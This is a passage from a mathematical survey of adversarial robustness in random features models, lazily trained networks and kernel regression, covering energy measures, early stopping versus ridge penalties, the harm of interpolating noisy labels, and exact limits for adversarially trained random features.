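| Random features, isotropic weights | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The isotropic random features model is the most robust of the four by the energy measure, but it has also learned the least.

### A worked example

When B is a multiple of the identity and the weights are isotropic, a short calculation gives both measures. Scale the target so that B = I/√d and ‖B‖ = 1. With every output weight equal to θ, the fitted matrix is A = θ Σ_j w_jw_jᵀ. The weight vectors have length close to 1, and the squared inner product of two different ones averages 1/d. Hence

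‖A‖² ≈ θ²(N + N²/d) = θ²N(1 + ρ),

and the inner product of A with B is θN/√d. The normalized error is

‖A − B‖² = θ²N(1 + ρ) − 2θN/√d + 1.

It is smallest at θ = 1/(√d(1 + ρ)), where

e = 1/(1 + ρ) and s = ‖A‖² = ρ/(1 + ρ).

With twice as many neurons as dimensions, the error is 1/3 and the energy is 2/3.

The general theorem of Dohmatob and Bietti gives the same energy, but their corollary for quadratic activations gives 1/4 at ρ = 2. The corollary's proof drops a term, which by itself would lower the value to 4/9. The printed formula also has 2/N in place of 1/N, which reduces it further to 1/4.

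Splitting A into its average over the random weights and its random deviations from that average explains the dropped term. The average is the target matrix multiplied by ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 2/3 here, and it has energy 4/9. The deviations are unrelated to the target and account for the other 2/9 of the energy. They also add 2/9 to the error, and the shrinkage of the average relative to the target adds the other 1/9.

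### Other activations

Dohmatob and Bietti present e + s = 1 as a general law for random features in the proportional limit. By their own formulas, it holds at every width for the quadratic activation, but for most other activations it holds only as N/d goes to infinity. In the Hermite expansion, which splits a function into uncorrelated polynomial components, the degree-k component has k times as much energy as variance. At finite width, a model with another activation also contains unwanted linear components, which reduce e + s, and unwanted components above degree two, which increase it.

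With isotropic weights, B proportional to the identity and ρ = 2, the theorem gives an error of about 0.482 and an energy of about 0.585 for a ReLU shifted to have mean zero, which add up to about 1.07. For the activation t + t² − 1, which has no component above degree two, the sum is about 0.98. These examples show that the sum need not equal 1, although it is close to 1 in both.

### Is this a tradeoff?

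Dohmatob and Bietti describe the relation e + s = 1 as a tradeoff between approximation and robustness. It holds for the solutions of unpenalized least squares, but many other functions have both lower error and lower energy. For example, multiplying the exact target by a constant c gives an error of (1 − c)² and an energy of c². For c = 2/3 these are 1/9 and 4/9, compared with 1/3 and 2/3 for the random features model at ρ = 2.

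Low energy is also weak evidence of robustness when the model has learned little, because adversarial risk includes the model's ordinary error. Dohmatob and Bietti justify using the energy to approximate adversarial risk only for models whose test error is already small, and those models have an energy close to the target's.

For the worked example, the adversarial risk has a simple limit. Scale the target to variance 1. The clean error is then nearly Gaussian with variance e, the gradient has nearly constant length √(2(1 − e)), and the model is nearly linear over a fixed attack radius ε. The risk formula for linear predictors then gives

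AR = e + 2√(2/π)·ε·√(2e(1 − e)) + 2ε²(1 − e).

| Model | Energy | AR at ε = 0.1 | AR at ε = 0.5 | AR at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero predictor | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random features, ρ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.37 | 2.40 |
| Random features, ρ = 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 2.73 |
| Random features, ρ = 10 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 2.56 |
| Exact target | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Under the weakest attack, adversarial risk falls steadily with width even though the energy rises. At ε = 0.5, the narrow models do worse than both the zero predictor and the exact target. Once ε exceeds about 0.71, the zero predictor has the lowest risk, because the attack moves the input without changing the label. Adversarial risk is a concave function of e, so no intermediate width has a lower risk than both extremes.

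With unlimited data and quadratic activations, none of these least-squares models is steeper than its target. Label noise makes interpolating models fragile by forcing them to be steeper than their targets, but in this setting excess steepness arises only if part of the random initial function remains after training.

### What remains of the initial function

A lazily trained network starts from a random function f_init, and training adds a correction to it. The models above include only the correction. Dohmatob and Bietti also study the complete network. For the NTK with quadratic activation, they state that the initial function doesn't change the average test error but adds its full energy to the network's. Intuitively, training corrects the network's values, but the network's gradient keeps a random component from initialization.

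With unlimited data and no penalty, however, this can't happen in Dohmatob and Bietti's model. The initial function is itself a quadratic form built from the vectors w_j, so the NTK features can reproduce it exactly. Least squares therefore subtracts it, and the complete network ends up with the same function as if it had started from zero. The statement about test error is correct, but the proof of the energy formula covers only the learned correction, which includes −f_init. They report that simulations with d = 450 and a million examples match their formula. By the same algebra, those curves can't describe the complete network at its exact least-squares minimum.

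Their theorem about training only the output layer avoids this problem. Let θ_0 be the initial output weights, drawn independently with mean zero and variance 1/N, and let U be the matrix of average products between features. A ridge penalty λ on the change in the weights leads to the solution

θ = θ_ridge + λ(U + λI)⁻¹θ_0,

where θ_ridge is the solution from a zero start. Without a penalty, the second term vanishes and the initial weights have no effect. With a very large penalty, the network stays untrained. Dohmatob and Bietti also use the penalty as a stand-in for stopping the training early, at a time proportional to 1/λ.

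For the quadratic activation and isotropic weights, nearly all eigenvalues of U are close to 2. The surviving part of the initial function then adds the same amount,

(λ/(2 + λ))²/‖B‖²,

to the normalized error and to the normalized energy. With ‖B‖ = 1 and λ = 2, both rise by 0.25. With ‖B‖ = 10, they rise by only 0.0025, so what matters is the size of the initial function relative to the target. The same comparison decides whether training makes a network steeper. The untrained network has a normalized energy of about 1/‖B‖², so fitting the target exactly raises the energy if ‖B‖ is above 1 and lowers it if ‖B‖ is below 1.

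A random remainder that adds energy also adds error, because its sign is independent of the rest of the model. But a remainder of high polynomial degree has much more energy than variance, so it can make a model considerably steeper while raising its test error only a little.

With finite data, part of the initial function can survive training even without a penalty. If a random features model has N features and n < N training examples, gradient descent never changes the component of θ_0 that is orthogonal to all the training examples' feature vectors. For random θ_0, this component accounts on average for a fraction 1 − n/N of the squared length of θ_0, and it affects predictions at new inputs. Pairing neurons so that their initial outputs cancel, as in the robust NTK model with an even activation, removes the problem.

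### Adversarial examples in untrained networks

The random initial function is already easy to attack. Consider a two-layer network

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x),

with random signs a_j, Gaussian weight vectors of length about 1, and an input of length √d. Its output is typically of order one, because N terms with random signs add up to about √N. By the same reasoning, the length of its gradient is of order one. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, show that the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A single step of constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output. The step is only about 1/√d of the input's length.

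Their theorem covers smooth activations at widths that grow more slowly than exponentially with d. For ReLU, it requires a width of at least order d log² d and at most about exp(d^0.24). They add that for ReLU the attacker could even use the direction Σ_j a_jw_j, which doesn't depend on the input. Daniely and Shacham had earlier proved a similar result for an attack that takes several gradient steps on ReLU networks with successively narrower layers.

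The upper limit on width left open the possibility that extremely wide networks are safer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed that limit, with a proof that covers almost any continuous activation and also the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide random network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth. Its proof uses the geometry of high-dimensional rotations to show that some nearby input produces an output of the opposite sign, but gives no method for finding that input. In experiments on untrained networks, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that the median relative distance to the closest adversarial example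 shrinks like 1/√d.

This doesn't make random networks unusually fragile. Montanari and Wu point out that when inputs are evenly spread, most lie close to the decision boundary of any classifier that assigns a substantial share of them to each class. They also prove that, in random networks, following the gradient from any given input leads to a nearby point across the boundary.

### Networks that stay near their initial weights

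In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) show that a network can remain this easy to attack after training. They study two-layer ReLU networks with fixed random signs as output weights and inputs of length 1. The initial weight vectors have length about √d, and training may move each by at most C/√N, for a constant C. The width must lie between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24).

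For any given input, with high probability over the initial weights, one gradient step whose length is of order 1/√d flips the prediction. This holds simultaneously for every network within the allowed distance, so no training algorithm, including adversarial training, can find a robust network there. For any distribution of data on the sphere, the robust classification error is at least 0.9 at an attack radius of order 1/√d, up to logarithms. For inputs rescaled to length √d, this radius is of order one.

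The proof makes precise the idea that a lazily trained network keeps its initial gradient. Moving N weight vectors by C/√N each can change the output by at most

(1/√N)·N·C/√N = C,

which is enough to fit labels of ±1. The initial gradient has length of order √d, and the movement changes it in two ways. The direct change in the weight vectors contributes at most C. In addition, about √N neurons may switch on or off at a given input, which contributes of order √d/N^(1/4). Both are much smaller than √d when the network is wide, and Wang and colleagues show that the gradient's length stays above √d/4. Training can thus change the network's predictions completely without removing the steepness that it started with.

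The result is most informative when the classes are well separated, because a smooth robust classifier then exists but lies outside the lazy regime. It doesn't apply when paired neurons cancel at initialization, because the initial function and its gradient are both zero.

The assumptions are restrictive. If the unspecified constant in the upper limit is 1, no width satisfies both limits unless d is at least about three million. The bound on weight movement also restricts the theorem to tasks that a network can learn with very little movement, which excludes difficult training sets. Fitting n random labels, for example, takes a total squared movement of order n, or about √(n/N) per weight vector, so C would have to grow like √n.

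Wang and colleagues tested such a task, distinguishing the handwritten digits 0 and 1 in MNIST. They shrank the images to between 25 and 784 pixels, trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons, and stopped training if any weight vector moved further than C/√N, with C between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1 percent. The smallest gradient step that flipped a prediction, relative to the input's length, shrank roughly like 1/√d, as the theorem predicts. This step was larger when the weights were allowed to move further.

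They also trained networks adversarially, projecting the weights back into the allowed region after each step. With 1,000 neurons and C = 10, accuracy under attack fell sharply once the attack radius exceeded about 5/√d on inputs of length 1. For full-size images, that radius is about 18 percent of the input's length, much larger than 1/√d alone would suggest.

In a further test on full-size images, they fixed the attack radius at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move. Accuracy under attack quickly dropped to zero when the limit was below about 25/√N, while slightly looser limits produced networks that resisted every attack they tried. For 1,000 neurons this threshold is about 0.8, less than 3 percent of a typical initial weight vector's length of 28. On this easy task, adversarial training had to move the weights only a little to overcome the initial network's fragility, but still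 further than the theorem's lazy regime allows.

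## Ridge penalties, early stopping and interpolation in fixed dimension

Starting a lazily trained network from a zero output removes the fragility of its random initial function, but the network can still become fragile by fitting noisy labels. How much this reduces robustness depends on how densely the training inputs fill the space. In the proportional limit, they lie far apart. If the dimension d stays fixed while the sample size n grows, any ball around a test input eventually contains many of them. In that setting, a well-chosen ridge penalty or stopping time gives the best possible adversarial risk up to a constant factor, while an exact fit makes the risk grow without limit.

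The inputs here lie in the cube [0, 1]^d, with a density bounded above and away from zero. The attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most r, staying inside the cube. The risk compares the prediction at the moved input with the target function g at the original one:

R(f) = E max_{‖Δ‖ ≤ r} (f(x + Δ) − g(x))².

Label noise at test time therefore doesn't count. The radius is measured relative to a cube of side 1, and because d is fixed, rescaling the inputs changes only constants.

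### The best achievable risk

Hou and colleagues take g from a Sobolev class of smoothness s. For a whole number s, this class contains the functions whose partial derivatives up to order s have a mean square below a fixed limit, and fractional values of s fill the gaps. The smallest risk that any method can guarantee for every target in the class is of order

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

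The term in r is the error the attack causes even for a perfect model, because the true function changes when its input moves. If s is at least 1, the target's mean squared slope is finite, so its value changes by about r and the squared error is about r². A rougher target can change by about r^s. More data can't reduce this term. The term in n is the best rate for clean inputs, which improves with smoothness and worsens with dimension.

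With n = 10,000, d = 2 and s = 1.5, the clean term is about 0.004, and an attack of radius 0.05 adds 0.0025, ignoring constants. The two terms are equal at a radius of about 0.063, and weaker attacks do not change the order of the risk.

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, had proved the same formula for Hölder classes, which limit the derivatives at every point instead of on average. They point out that the critical radius is largest at smoothness 1. For n = 10,000 and d = 2, it is about 0.05 at smoothness 0.5, 0.1 at smoothness 1 and 0.03 at smoothness 3. As smoothness increases beyond 1, the clean error keeps falling but the attack term stays at r², so a weaker attack is enough to dominate the risk.

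A low clean error isn't enough to reach this rate. In an example from Peng and Yang, the target is zero on an interval and the predictor is wrong only at e^n equally spaced points. A random test input almost surely misses them all, but an attack of radius e^(−n) can always reach one.

### How ridge regression and early stopping reach it

The error under attack has two parts:

f(x + Δ) − g(x) = [f(x) − g(x)] + [f(x + Δ) − f(x)].

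The first bracket is the clean error. For the second, Hou and colleagues show that if s > d/2, the mean square of the largest change within radius r is at most a constant times r^(2 min(1, s)) times the squared Sobolev norm of f. A method therefore reaches the best rate if its clean error is optimal and its Sobolev norm stays bounded as n grows.

If the squared error is averaged over the examples, kernel ridge regression with a Sobolev norm penalty has an optimal clean error when the penalty λ is of order n^(−2s/(2s + d)). To guarantee a bounded norm, Hou and colleagues replace the fitted function with the closest function in the Sobolev class. This projection can't increase the distance to the target, because the class is convex and contains the target.

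When s ≤ d/2, functions in the class can be unbounded, so Hou and colleagues penalize a stronger norm, project as before, and remove all frequencies above 1/r to keep the result from oscillating much within the attacker's reach. The cutoff requires knowing r, and they prove that no single method that ignores r can attain the rate at every radius.

For lazily trained networks, early stopping takes the place of both the penalty and the projection. The NTK of a ReLU network with at least two hidden layers has the same function space as a Sobolev class of smoothness (d + 1)/2. Suppose the network starts from a zero output and trains by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For a target of smoothness s > d/2, the right stopping time is of order

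t* = n^((d + 1)/(2s + d)).

At that time the clean error is optimal and the expected Sobolev norm is still bounded, so the stopped NTK predictor attains the best adversarial rate. A sufficiently wide network trained the same way also attains this rate. In the example above, t* is about 250, again ignoring constants.

The stopping time doesn't depend on r, so training that is optimal for clean inputs is also optimal under attack, up to a constant factor. In the exact high-dimensional ridge formula, an attack always raises the best penalty. The two results are compatible because rates omit constant factors. The stopping time does depend on the smoothness s, which is unknown in practice. For ridge regression with a frequency cutoff, Hou and colleagues choose the penalty by comparing fits at different penalties, which increases their bound by a factor of at most log⁵ n.

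### Stopping time as an inverse ridge penalty

Divide the kernel matrix K(X, X) by n, and let μ be one of the eigenvalues of the result. Along the corresponding eigenvector, gradient flow from zero closes the gap to the labels at rate μ. After time t it has fitted a fraction

1 − exp(−μt)

of that component of the labels, whereas ridge regression fits a fraction μ/(μ + λ). With λ = 1/t, the two fractions are 9.5 and 9.1 percent when μt = 0.1, 63 and 50 percent when μt = 1, and almost 100 and 91 percent when μt = 10. Both methods fit the directions with large eigenvalues first. A smooth target lies mostly in those directions, while the noise spreads evenly over all n of them, so stopping early captures most of the target and leaves out most of the noise.

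Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that stopping gradient flow at time t in linear regression gives weights whose expected squared error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. This holds for every t and any training inputs. The same factor holds for prediction error on new inputs when averaged over target directions.

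*Robust Linear Regression* extends the comparison to adversarial risk, for Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. For Euclidean attacks of any radius, some stopping time gives an adversarial risk at most 1.69 times that of the best linear predictor. If the inputs are also isotropic, the best stopping time gives the same risk as the best linear predictor.

Early stopping can fail badly when the attacker can perturb the inputs more in some directions than in others. In one example, two independent inputs have variance 1 and true weights (1/√m, 1), and the attacker's perturbations fill an ellipse that extends r√m along the first input but only r/√m along the second. A model that ignores the first input can have a risk that goes to zero as m grows. But gradient descent from zero learns both weights at the same relative speed, so every model on its path is a multiple of the true weights and has a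 risk above a fixed positive level. *Robust Linear Regression* restores the factor of 1.69 by rescaling the inputs to match the attack before training.

### Why exact fitting fails

If training continues indefinitely, the NTK predictor becomes the minimum-norm interpolator, which reproduces the noisy label at every training point. An attacker who can move a test input by up to r can therefore move it to the training point within that distance that has the most extreme noise. When the inputs are evenly spread, a ball of radius r around a test input holds about nV_d r^d training points, where V_d is the volume of the unit ball. For n = 10,000, d = 2 and r = 0.05, that is about 79 points.

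Among 79 Gaussian noise values, the largest in absolute value is typically about 2.6 standard deviations. If the target is almost zero across the ball, the squared error under attack averages at least about seven times the noise variance τ². With a million examples, the ball holds about 7,900 points and this lower bound rises to about 16τ².

In general, the largest of k Gaussian noise values is about τ√(2 log k), so its square grows like log k. Hou and colleagues turn this into a lower bound: if n·r^d → ∞, the noise is Gaussian and the target is bounded, the interpolator's adversarial risk is at least a constant times

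log(n·r^d).

A predictor that is zero everywhere has bounded risk, so the interpolator eventually does worse than it. The theorem is about the minimum-norm interpolator, but its proof uses only the fact that the function fits every label exactly.

Hou and colleagues prove the same bound for training that stops at any time beyond n^(1 + 6/d). The slowest part of the fit depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs. That distance is about n^(−2/d), so fitting all the training data should take about n^(1 + 2/d) time. The theorem's larger exponent allows for unusually close pairs. In the running example, the theorem applies only after time 10^16, whereas the optimal stopping time is about 250.

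*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) shows that the harm begins much earlier. For Sobolev kernels on a sphere, including ReLU NTKs, it proves that the expected clean error stays above a fixed fraction of τ² once the training time exceeds a multiple of n^(2s/d) or the ridge penalty is below a multiple of n^(−2s/d), where s is now the smoothness of the kernel's function space. For an NTK on a two-dimensional sphere, n^(2s/d) is n^1.5, or about a million when n = 10,000. Adversarial risk is never lower than clean risk, so it can't vanish either.

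Haas and colleagues show that, for a range of Sobolev kernels, this failure also occurs without an exact fit. It occurs whenever the training error is below τ² by a fixed fraction and the function's norm is at most a constant times the minimum-norm interpolator's. Each fitted noise value disturbs the function over a region with volume of order 1/n, and about n such regions together cover a fixed share of the space.

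### Adding narrow spikes to the kernel

Clean error can vanish despite an exact fit if the disturbed regions are much smaller. Haas and colleagues achieve this by adding a narrow spike to an ordinary kernel:

k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ·k_spike(x, x′).

The spike kernel equals 1 when x = x′ and drops to almost zero within a very short distance. It is almost zero between distinct training inputs, so the kernel matrix is close to K_smooth + ρI, and the spike acts as a ridge penalty of size ρ. The diagonal term of high-dimensional kernels has the same effect, but here the designer has to add it. With suitable choices of ρ and the spike width, the interpolator's clean error falls at the best possible rate up to a factor of log² n.

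The same idea works for wide networks if we add a small, fast oscillation to the activation. Haas and colleagues added a sine wave of amplitude 0.014 and frequency 100 to the ReLU in a two-layer network with 20,000 neurons, then trained it on 15 noisy points on a circle. The network fitted all the labels and still predicted nearly as well as possible, whereas overfitting hurt the predictions of a plain ReLU network.

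The advantage disappears under attack. Hou and colleagues study an NTK with a spike of height n^(−1/5) and width n^(−3/d). For n = 10,000 and d = 2, the width is one millionth of the square's side. Only about three in a million random inputs fall within ten widths of a training point, which explains the low clean error. But an attack of radius 0.05 can still reach about 79 spikes. They prove that the adversarial risk again grows at least like log(n·r^d) after time n^(1 + 6/d), even though the interpolator is consistent on clean inputs.

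### All interpolators of smooth functions

Could a better-designed interpolator avoid the problem? Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, answer this for every method at once. They consider all predictors that miss each training label by at most δ, and targets of Hölder smoothness β. The best worst-case risk of such a predictor is of order

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + A,

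where A is the average, over test inputs, of the expected largest value of (|ξ_i| − δ)² among the training points within reach, counting only noise values larger than δ. To show that this risk is attainable, they take an optimal robust predictor and change it only at the training inputs, or very close to them. The cost A depends on how closely the predictor must fit:

- If δ is at least a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n), A is negligible and the predictor can be as robust as any other. The constraint is then very weak, since even the true function would usually satisfy it.
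- If δ is at least a constant but at most of order (log n)^a for some a < 1/2, and r is at least of order n^(−1/d), the risk falls more slowly than any power of n.
- If δ is at most a constant multiple of the noise's standard deviation, A is about n·r^d when this number is small, because that is roughly the chance of having a training point within reach. Once n·r^d is of order one, the risk no longer converges to zero. When it exceeds a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(n·r^d).

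For n = 10,000, d = 2 and β = 1.5, an unrestricted predictor keeps its clean rate up to a radius of about 0.06. A predictor that fits the data closely keeps that rate only up to about 0.0006, and its risk doesn't converge beyond a radius of about 0.01. These figures again ignore constants.

Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. However, their condition on the network is strict. It requires a mean squared training error of order τ²/n, when a much larger error, half the noise level, would already count as memorization.

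They also simulated several methods with 80 examples of the target x³ − x on the interval from −2 to 2, with noise of variance 0.5. The table gives median risks over 100 runs.

| Method | Largest miss allowed at a label | Clean risk | Risk at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial fit | No limit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same fit, altered at the training inputs | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same fit, altered at the training inputs | 0.30 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
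| Interpolating local polynomial | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm ReLU network | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three predictors differ only at isolated points, so their clean risks are identical. Their risks under attack differ, even though an interval of radius 0.05 contains only two training inputs on average. The network's result varied greatly between runs.

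More data can make interpolators worse, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". With a fixed attack radius, more examples put more noisy labels within the attacker's reach. For the target x + cos(3x) and r = 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples lowered the local polynomial's risk from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating version's risk from 1.233 to 2.246. The average number of training inputs within reach grew from 4 to 15.

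### Risk over training time

The theorems predict that adversarial risk should first fall and then rise during training. Hou and colleagues tested this by evaluating the exact formula for NTK gradient flow on three datasets:

- one-dimensional inputs with target sin(2πx) and noise of standard deviation 0.3
- five-dimensional inputs with the sine of 2π times their average as target and the same noise
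- a diabetes dataset with ten patient measurements, standardized and projected onto the unit sphere

The attack radii were 0 (clean inputs), 0.02 and 0.05. Every risk curve was U-shaped. On the one-dimensional dataset, the risk climbed steeply late in training, while on the other two datasets it leveled off above its minimum. A ReLU network with 100,000 neurons, trained on ten one-dimensional examples, also had a U-shaped risk curve, and its final function had sharp peaks at the noisy labels.

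Hou and colleagues interpret all these late increases as confirming their lower bound, but only the one-dimensional case fits the bound well. With 400 examples, an interval of radius 0.05 contains about 40 training inputs. In five dimensions, fewer than one in a thousand balls of the same radius would contain any. The curves for clean inputs were also U-shaped, so ordinary overfitting probably explains much of the increase in five dimensions.

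Peng and Yang found a similar pattern in a network with three hidden layers, trained on data from 300 cars to predict fuel consumption. When the only inputs were weight and horsepower, each scaled to the range from 0 to 1, the median clean error rose by 14 percent between epochs 30 and 1,000. Under attacks that could change each input by up to 0.1, the error rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The error under attack was lowest at epoch 20, and the clean error was lowest at epoch 30. The best stopping time can therefore be earlier under attack, even though the theoretical rate for the NTK doesn't require earlier stopping.

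Smoothing a fully trained model is an alternative to early stopping. Hou and colleagues averaged predictions over randomly perturbed copies of each input after discarding extreme values. This kept the risk stable in one dimension, even after very long training, but worked poorly on the five-dimensional and diabetes data.

### What the density condition demands as d grows

The logarithmic lower bound needs many training points in each ball, and the number of examples required grows very fast with dimension. At r = 0.05, an average of one point per ball takes 127 examples in two dimensions, about 610,000 in five and about 4 trillion in ten. The required number still grows exponentially if the radius scales with the input's length. Uniform inputs in the cube have length about √(d/3), and for an attack of 10 percent of that length, n must grow roughly like 4^d.

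Peng and Yang consider this sparsity an advantage for interpolators because the radius at which the interpolators' risk stops converging, about n^(−1/d), increases with d. For n = 10,000, it rises from 0.01 in two dimensions to 0.4 in ten. But learning also becomes harder as d increases. For the same n and smoothness 1.5, the best clean rate worsens from about 0.004 in two dimensions to 0.12 in ten.

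In the proportional limit, n grows only as fast as d, so a typical test input has no training point within reach and the bound doesn't apply. Interpolation can still do harm there by increasing the norm of the fitted linear weights, as in the exact ridge formula and Hao and Zhang's divergence result. Hou and colleagues leave open what happens to the NTK when d grows with n.

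## An exact formula for adversarially trained random features

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on training inputs after each has received its worst perturbation within the attack radius, whereas ridge penalties and early stopping make a model less steep without using that radius. Hassani and Javanmard found an exact limit for the adversarial risk of a random features model trained adversarially. An optimization problem over five numbers determines this limit, which depends on the width, sample size, noise and attack radius.

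### The training problem

The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the labels are the unit-length linear target β·x plus Gaussian noise of variance τ². The first-layer weight vectors w_j are uniform on the unit sphere, so each w_j·x is a standard Gaussian variable. The activation is a shifted ReLU,

σ(t) = max(0, t) − 1/√(2π),

where the constant makes every feature average zero, like the labels. In the proportional limit, N/d → ψ1 and n/d → ψ2, while the attack radius ε stays fixed.

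Write W for the N-by-d matrix whose rows are the w_j, and σ(Wx) for the vector of features at x. The learner chooses the output weights θ to minimize

(1/2n) Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} (y_i − θ·σ(W(x_i + δ_i)))².

This objective is convex in θ because it is an average of maxima of convex functions, but the inner maximum is hard to compute. If σ were linear, the worst error would be |r| + ε‖Wᵀθ‖, where r is the clean residual. With a ReLU, the slope of the output with respect to δ changes wherever a neuron switches on or off, so the worst perturbation has no closed form.

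### Few neurons switch under attack

The linear formula for the worst error still holds approximately, because an attack of fixed radius switches few neurons. Hassani and Javanmard prove this by counting the neurons that switch.

About d^(2/3) neurons, a share of about d^(−1/3), have w_j·x within d^(−1/3) of zero. Any other neuron switches only if the attack moves w_j·x by more than d^(−1/3). The squared movements add up to ‖Wδ‖², which is at most a constant times ε², so this can happen for at most about d^(2/3) of them. In total, at most about d^(2/3) of the N neurons can switch, up to a logarithmic factor. For a perturbation in a direction unrelated to the weights, the expected share of neurons that switch is ε/(π√d), or 1.1 percent for ε = 1 and d = 784.

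If no output weight is much larger than 1/√d, these neurons together change the output by at most about

d^(−1/2) · √(d^(2/3)) = d^(−1/6).

Up to an error of order log d/d^(1/6), the worst error is then

|y − θ·σ(Wx)| + ε‖Wᵀ diag(1[Wx > 0]) θ‖.

The diagonal matrix keeps the neurons that are active at x and removes the others, so the vector inside the norm is the model's gradient with respect to its input.

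To show that no output weight is too large, the proof adds a small penalty to the loss,

(ζ/2)(‖θ‖² + (√(log d)/d)(Σ_j θ_j)²),

and lets ζ go to zero after d has gone to infinity. Comparing the trained weights with θ = 0 bounds their total length. For a single weight, the proof compares the full model with one that lacks that neuron. The missing neuron's weight vector is independent of everything else, so its feature is almost uncorrelated with the remaining residuals, and adding it to the model gives it a weight of at most order √(log d/d).

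### One slope for nearly every training example

The gradient still depends on which neurons are active at x. Averaging its squared length over x gives a quadratic form in θ, written ‖Jθ‖². The entry of J² for neurons j and k is w_j·w_k times the probability that both are active,

(π − arccos(w_j·w_k))/(2π).

This probability is 1/2 for a neuron paired with itself and close to 1/4 for two different neurons, whose weight vectors are nearly orthogonal. Hence

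‖Jθ‖² ≈ ¼‖Wᵀθ‖² + ¼‖θ‖².

The approximation leaves out a term proportional to (Σ_j θ_j)²/d, which the second part of the penalty makes negligible. (Parts of the paper's appendix use J for the matrix called J² here.)

For a θ chosen in advance, the squared gradient length at a random input is close to ‖Jθ‖² with high probability. But the trained θ depends on the training inputs, so the model could be unusually flat at those inputs. Hassani and Javanmard show that, for all admissible θ at once, this can happen at only a vanishing share of the training inputs. For one fixed θ, the probability that the gradient length is unusual at a larger share of the n inputs is so small that it remains negligible after a union bound over a fine grid of all admissible θ.

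These error bounds shrink too slowly to be useful guarantees for models of realistic size. The bound on the share of exceptional inputs is of order 1/√(log d), which is about 0.27 at d = 1,000,000, and log d/d^(1/6) is still above 1 at that dimension. The evidence that the limit is accurate at realistic sizes comes from simulations with d = 100, n = 300 and τ² = 0.5, in which the average risk after gradient descent on the adversarial loss closely matched the predicted curves.

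### The attack as a data-dependent penalty

With one slope for all examples, the training loss becomes

(1/2n) Σ_i (|r_i| + ε‖Jθ‖)².

Leaving out the factor ½ and expanding the square gives

mean(r²) + 2ε·mean|r|·‖Jθ‖ + ε²‖Jθ‖².

The first term is ordinary least squares, and the last is a ridge penalty of strength ε² on the model's slope. The middle term multiplies the slope by the average size of the residuals. When the model fits poorly, each unit of slope is expensive, and as the residuals shrink, the penalty weakens. At the solution, the slope therefore feels the same pull as from a ridge penalty of strength

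ε² + ε·mean|r|/‖Jθ‖,

which depends on the data and on the fitted model itself.

Neither factor of the middle term is squared, which has two consequences. The absolute-value penalty on residuals pushes some of them to exactly zero, so adversarial training fits some of the noisy labels exactly, even when it leaves errors on the others. The unsquared norm ‖Jθ‖ can likewise push all the output weights to zero. This happens when a small step from θ = 0 in any direction improves the fit by less than the added slope increases the loss. With N = n = 3d and τ² = 0.5, training returns the zero function once ε exceeds about 1.24. With unlimited data, no linear predictor beats the zero function beyond ε ≈ 1.02, so between these two radii training still fits a nonzero model even though the zero function would do better.

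### Replacing the nonlinear features with noise

The residuals still contain nonlinear features. Split the activation into a linear part and a remainder,

σ(t) = μ1·t + μ2·σ⊥(t),

where σ⊥(t) has mean zero, variance one and no correlation with t when t is standard Gaussian. For the shifted ReLU,

μ1 = 1/2 and μ2² = 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091.

Gaussian equivalence means that replacing the remainders σ⊥(w_j·x) with independent standard Gaussian variables u_j changes neither the training loss nor the risk in the limit. The features become

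½Wx + μ2u,

a linear function of the input plus noise. The replacement is plausible because the remainders of two neurons with nearly orthogonal weight vectors are almost uncorrelated. (The appendix gives their covariance as cubic in w_j·w_k. For ReLU it has a quadratic term, (w_j·w_k)²/(4π), but the penalty on the sum of the weights removes its effect as well.)

In the equivalent model, the clean test error for given output weights is

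s² = τ² + ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖² + μ2²‖θ‖²,

and the adversarial risk follows from the formula for linear predictors, with ‖Jθ‖ in place of the length of the weights:

s² + 2√(2/π)·ε·s·‖Jθ‖ + ε²‖Jθ‖².

The nonlinear remainder adds 0.091‖θ‖² to the clean error but 0.25‖θ‖² to the squared slope. Although the remainder's values look like noise, an attacker can exploit its slope at each input. The equivalent model must therefore keep J from the original network, because differentiating ½Wx + μ2u with respect to x would miss the remainder's contribution to the slope.

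For a fixed θ, the equivalence follows from a central limit theorem, since θ·σ(Wx) is a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms. This argument doesn't cover the trained θ, which depends on every training example. For that case, Hassani and Javanmard use a technique that Hu and Lu developed for training without attacks, which replaces the nonlinear features of one training example at a time with their Gaussian counterparts. Each replacement changes the expected minimum loss (or the expectation of any smooth, bounded function of that minimum) by much less than 1/d, so all n replacements together change it by a vanishing amount.

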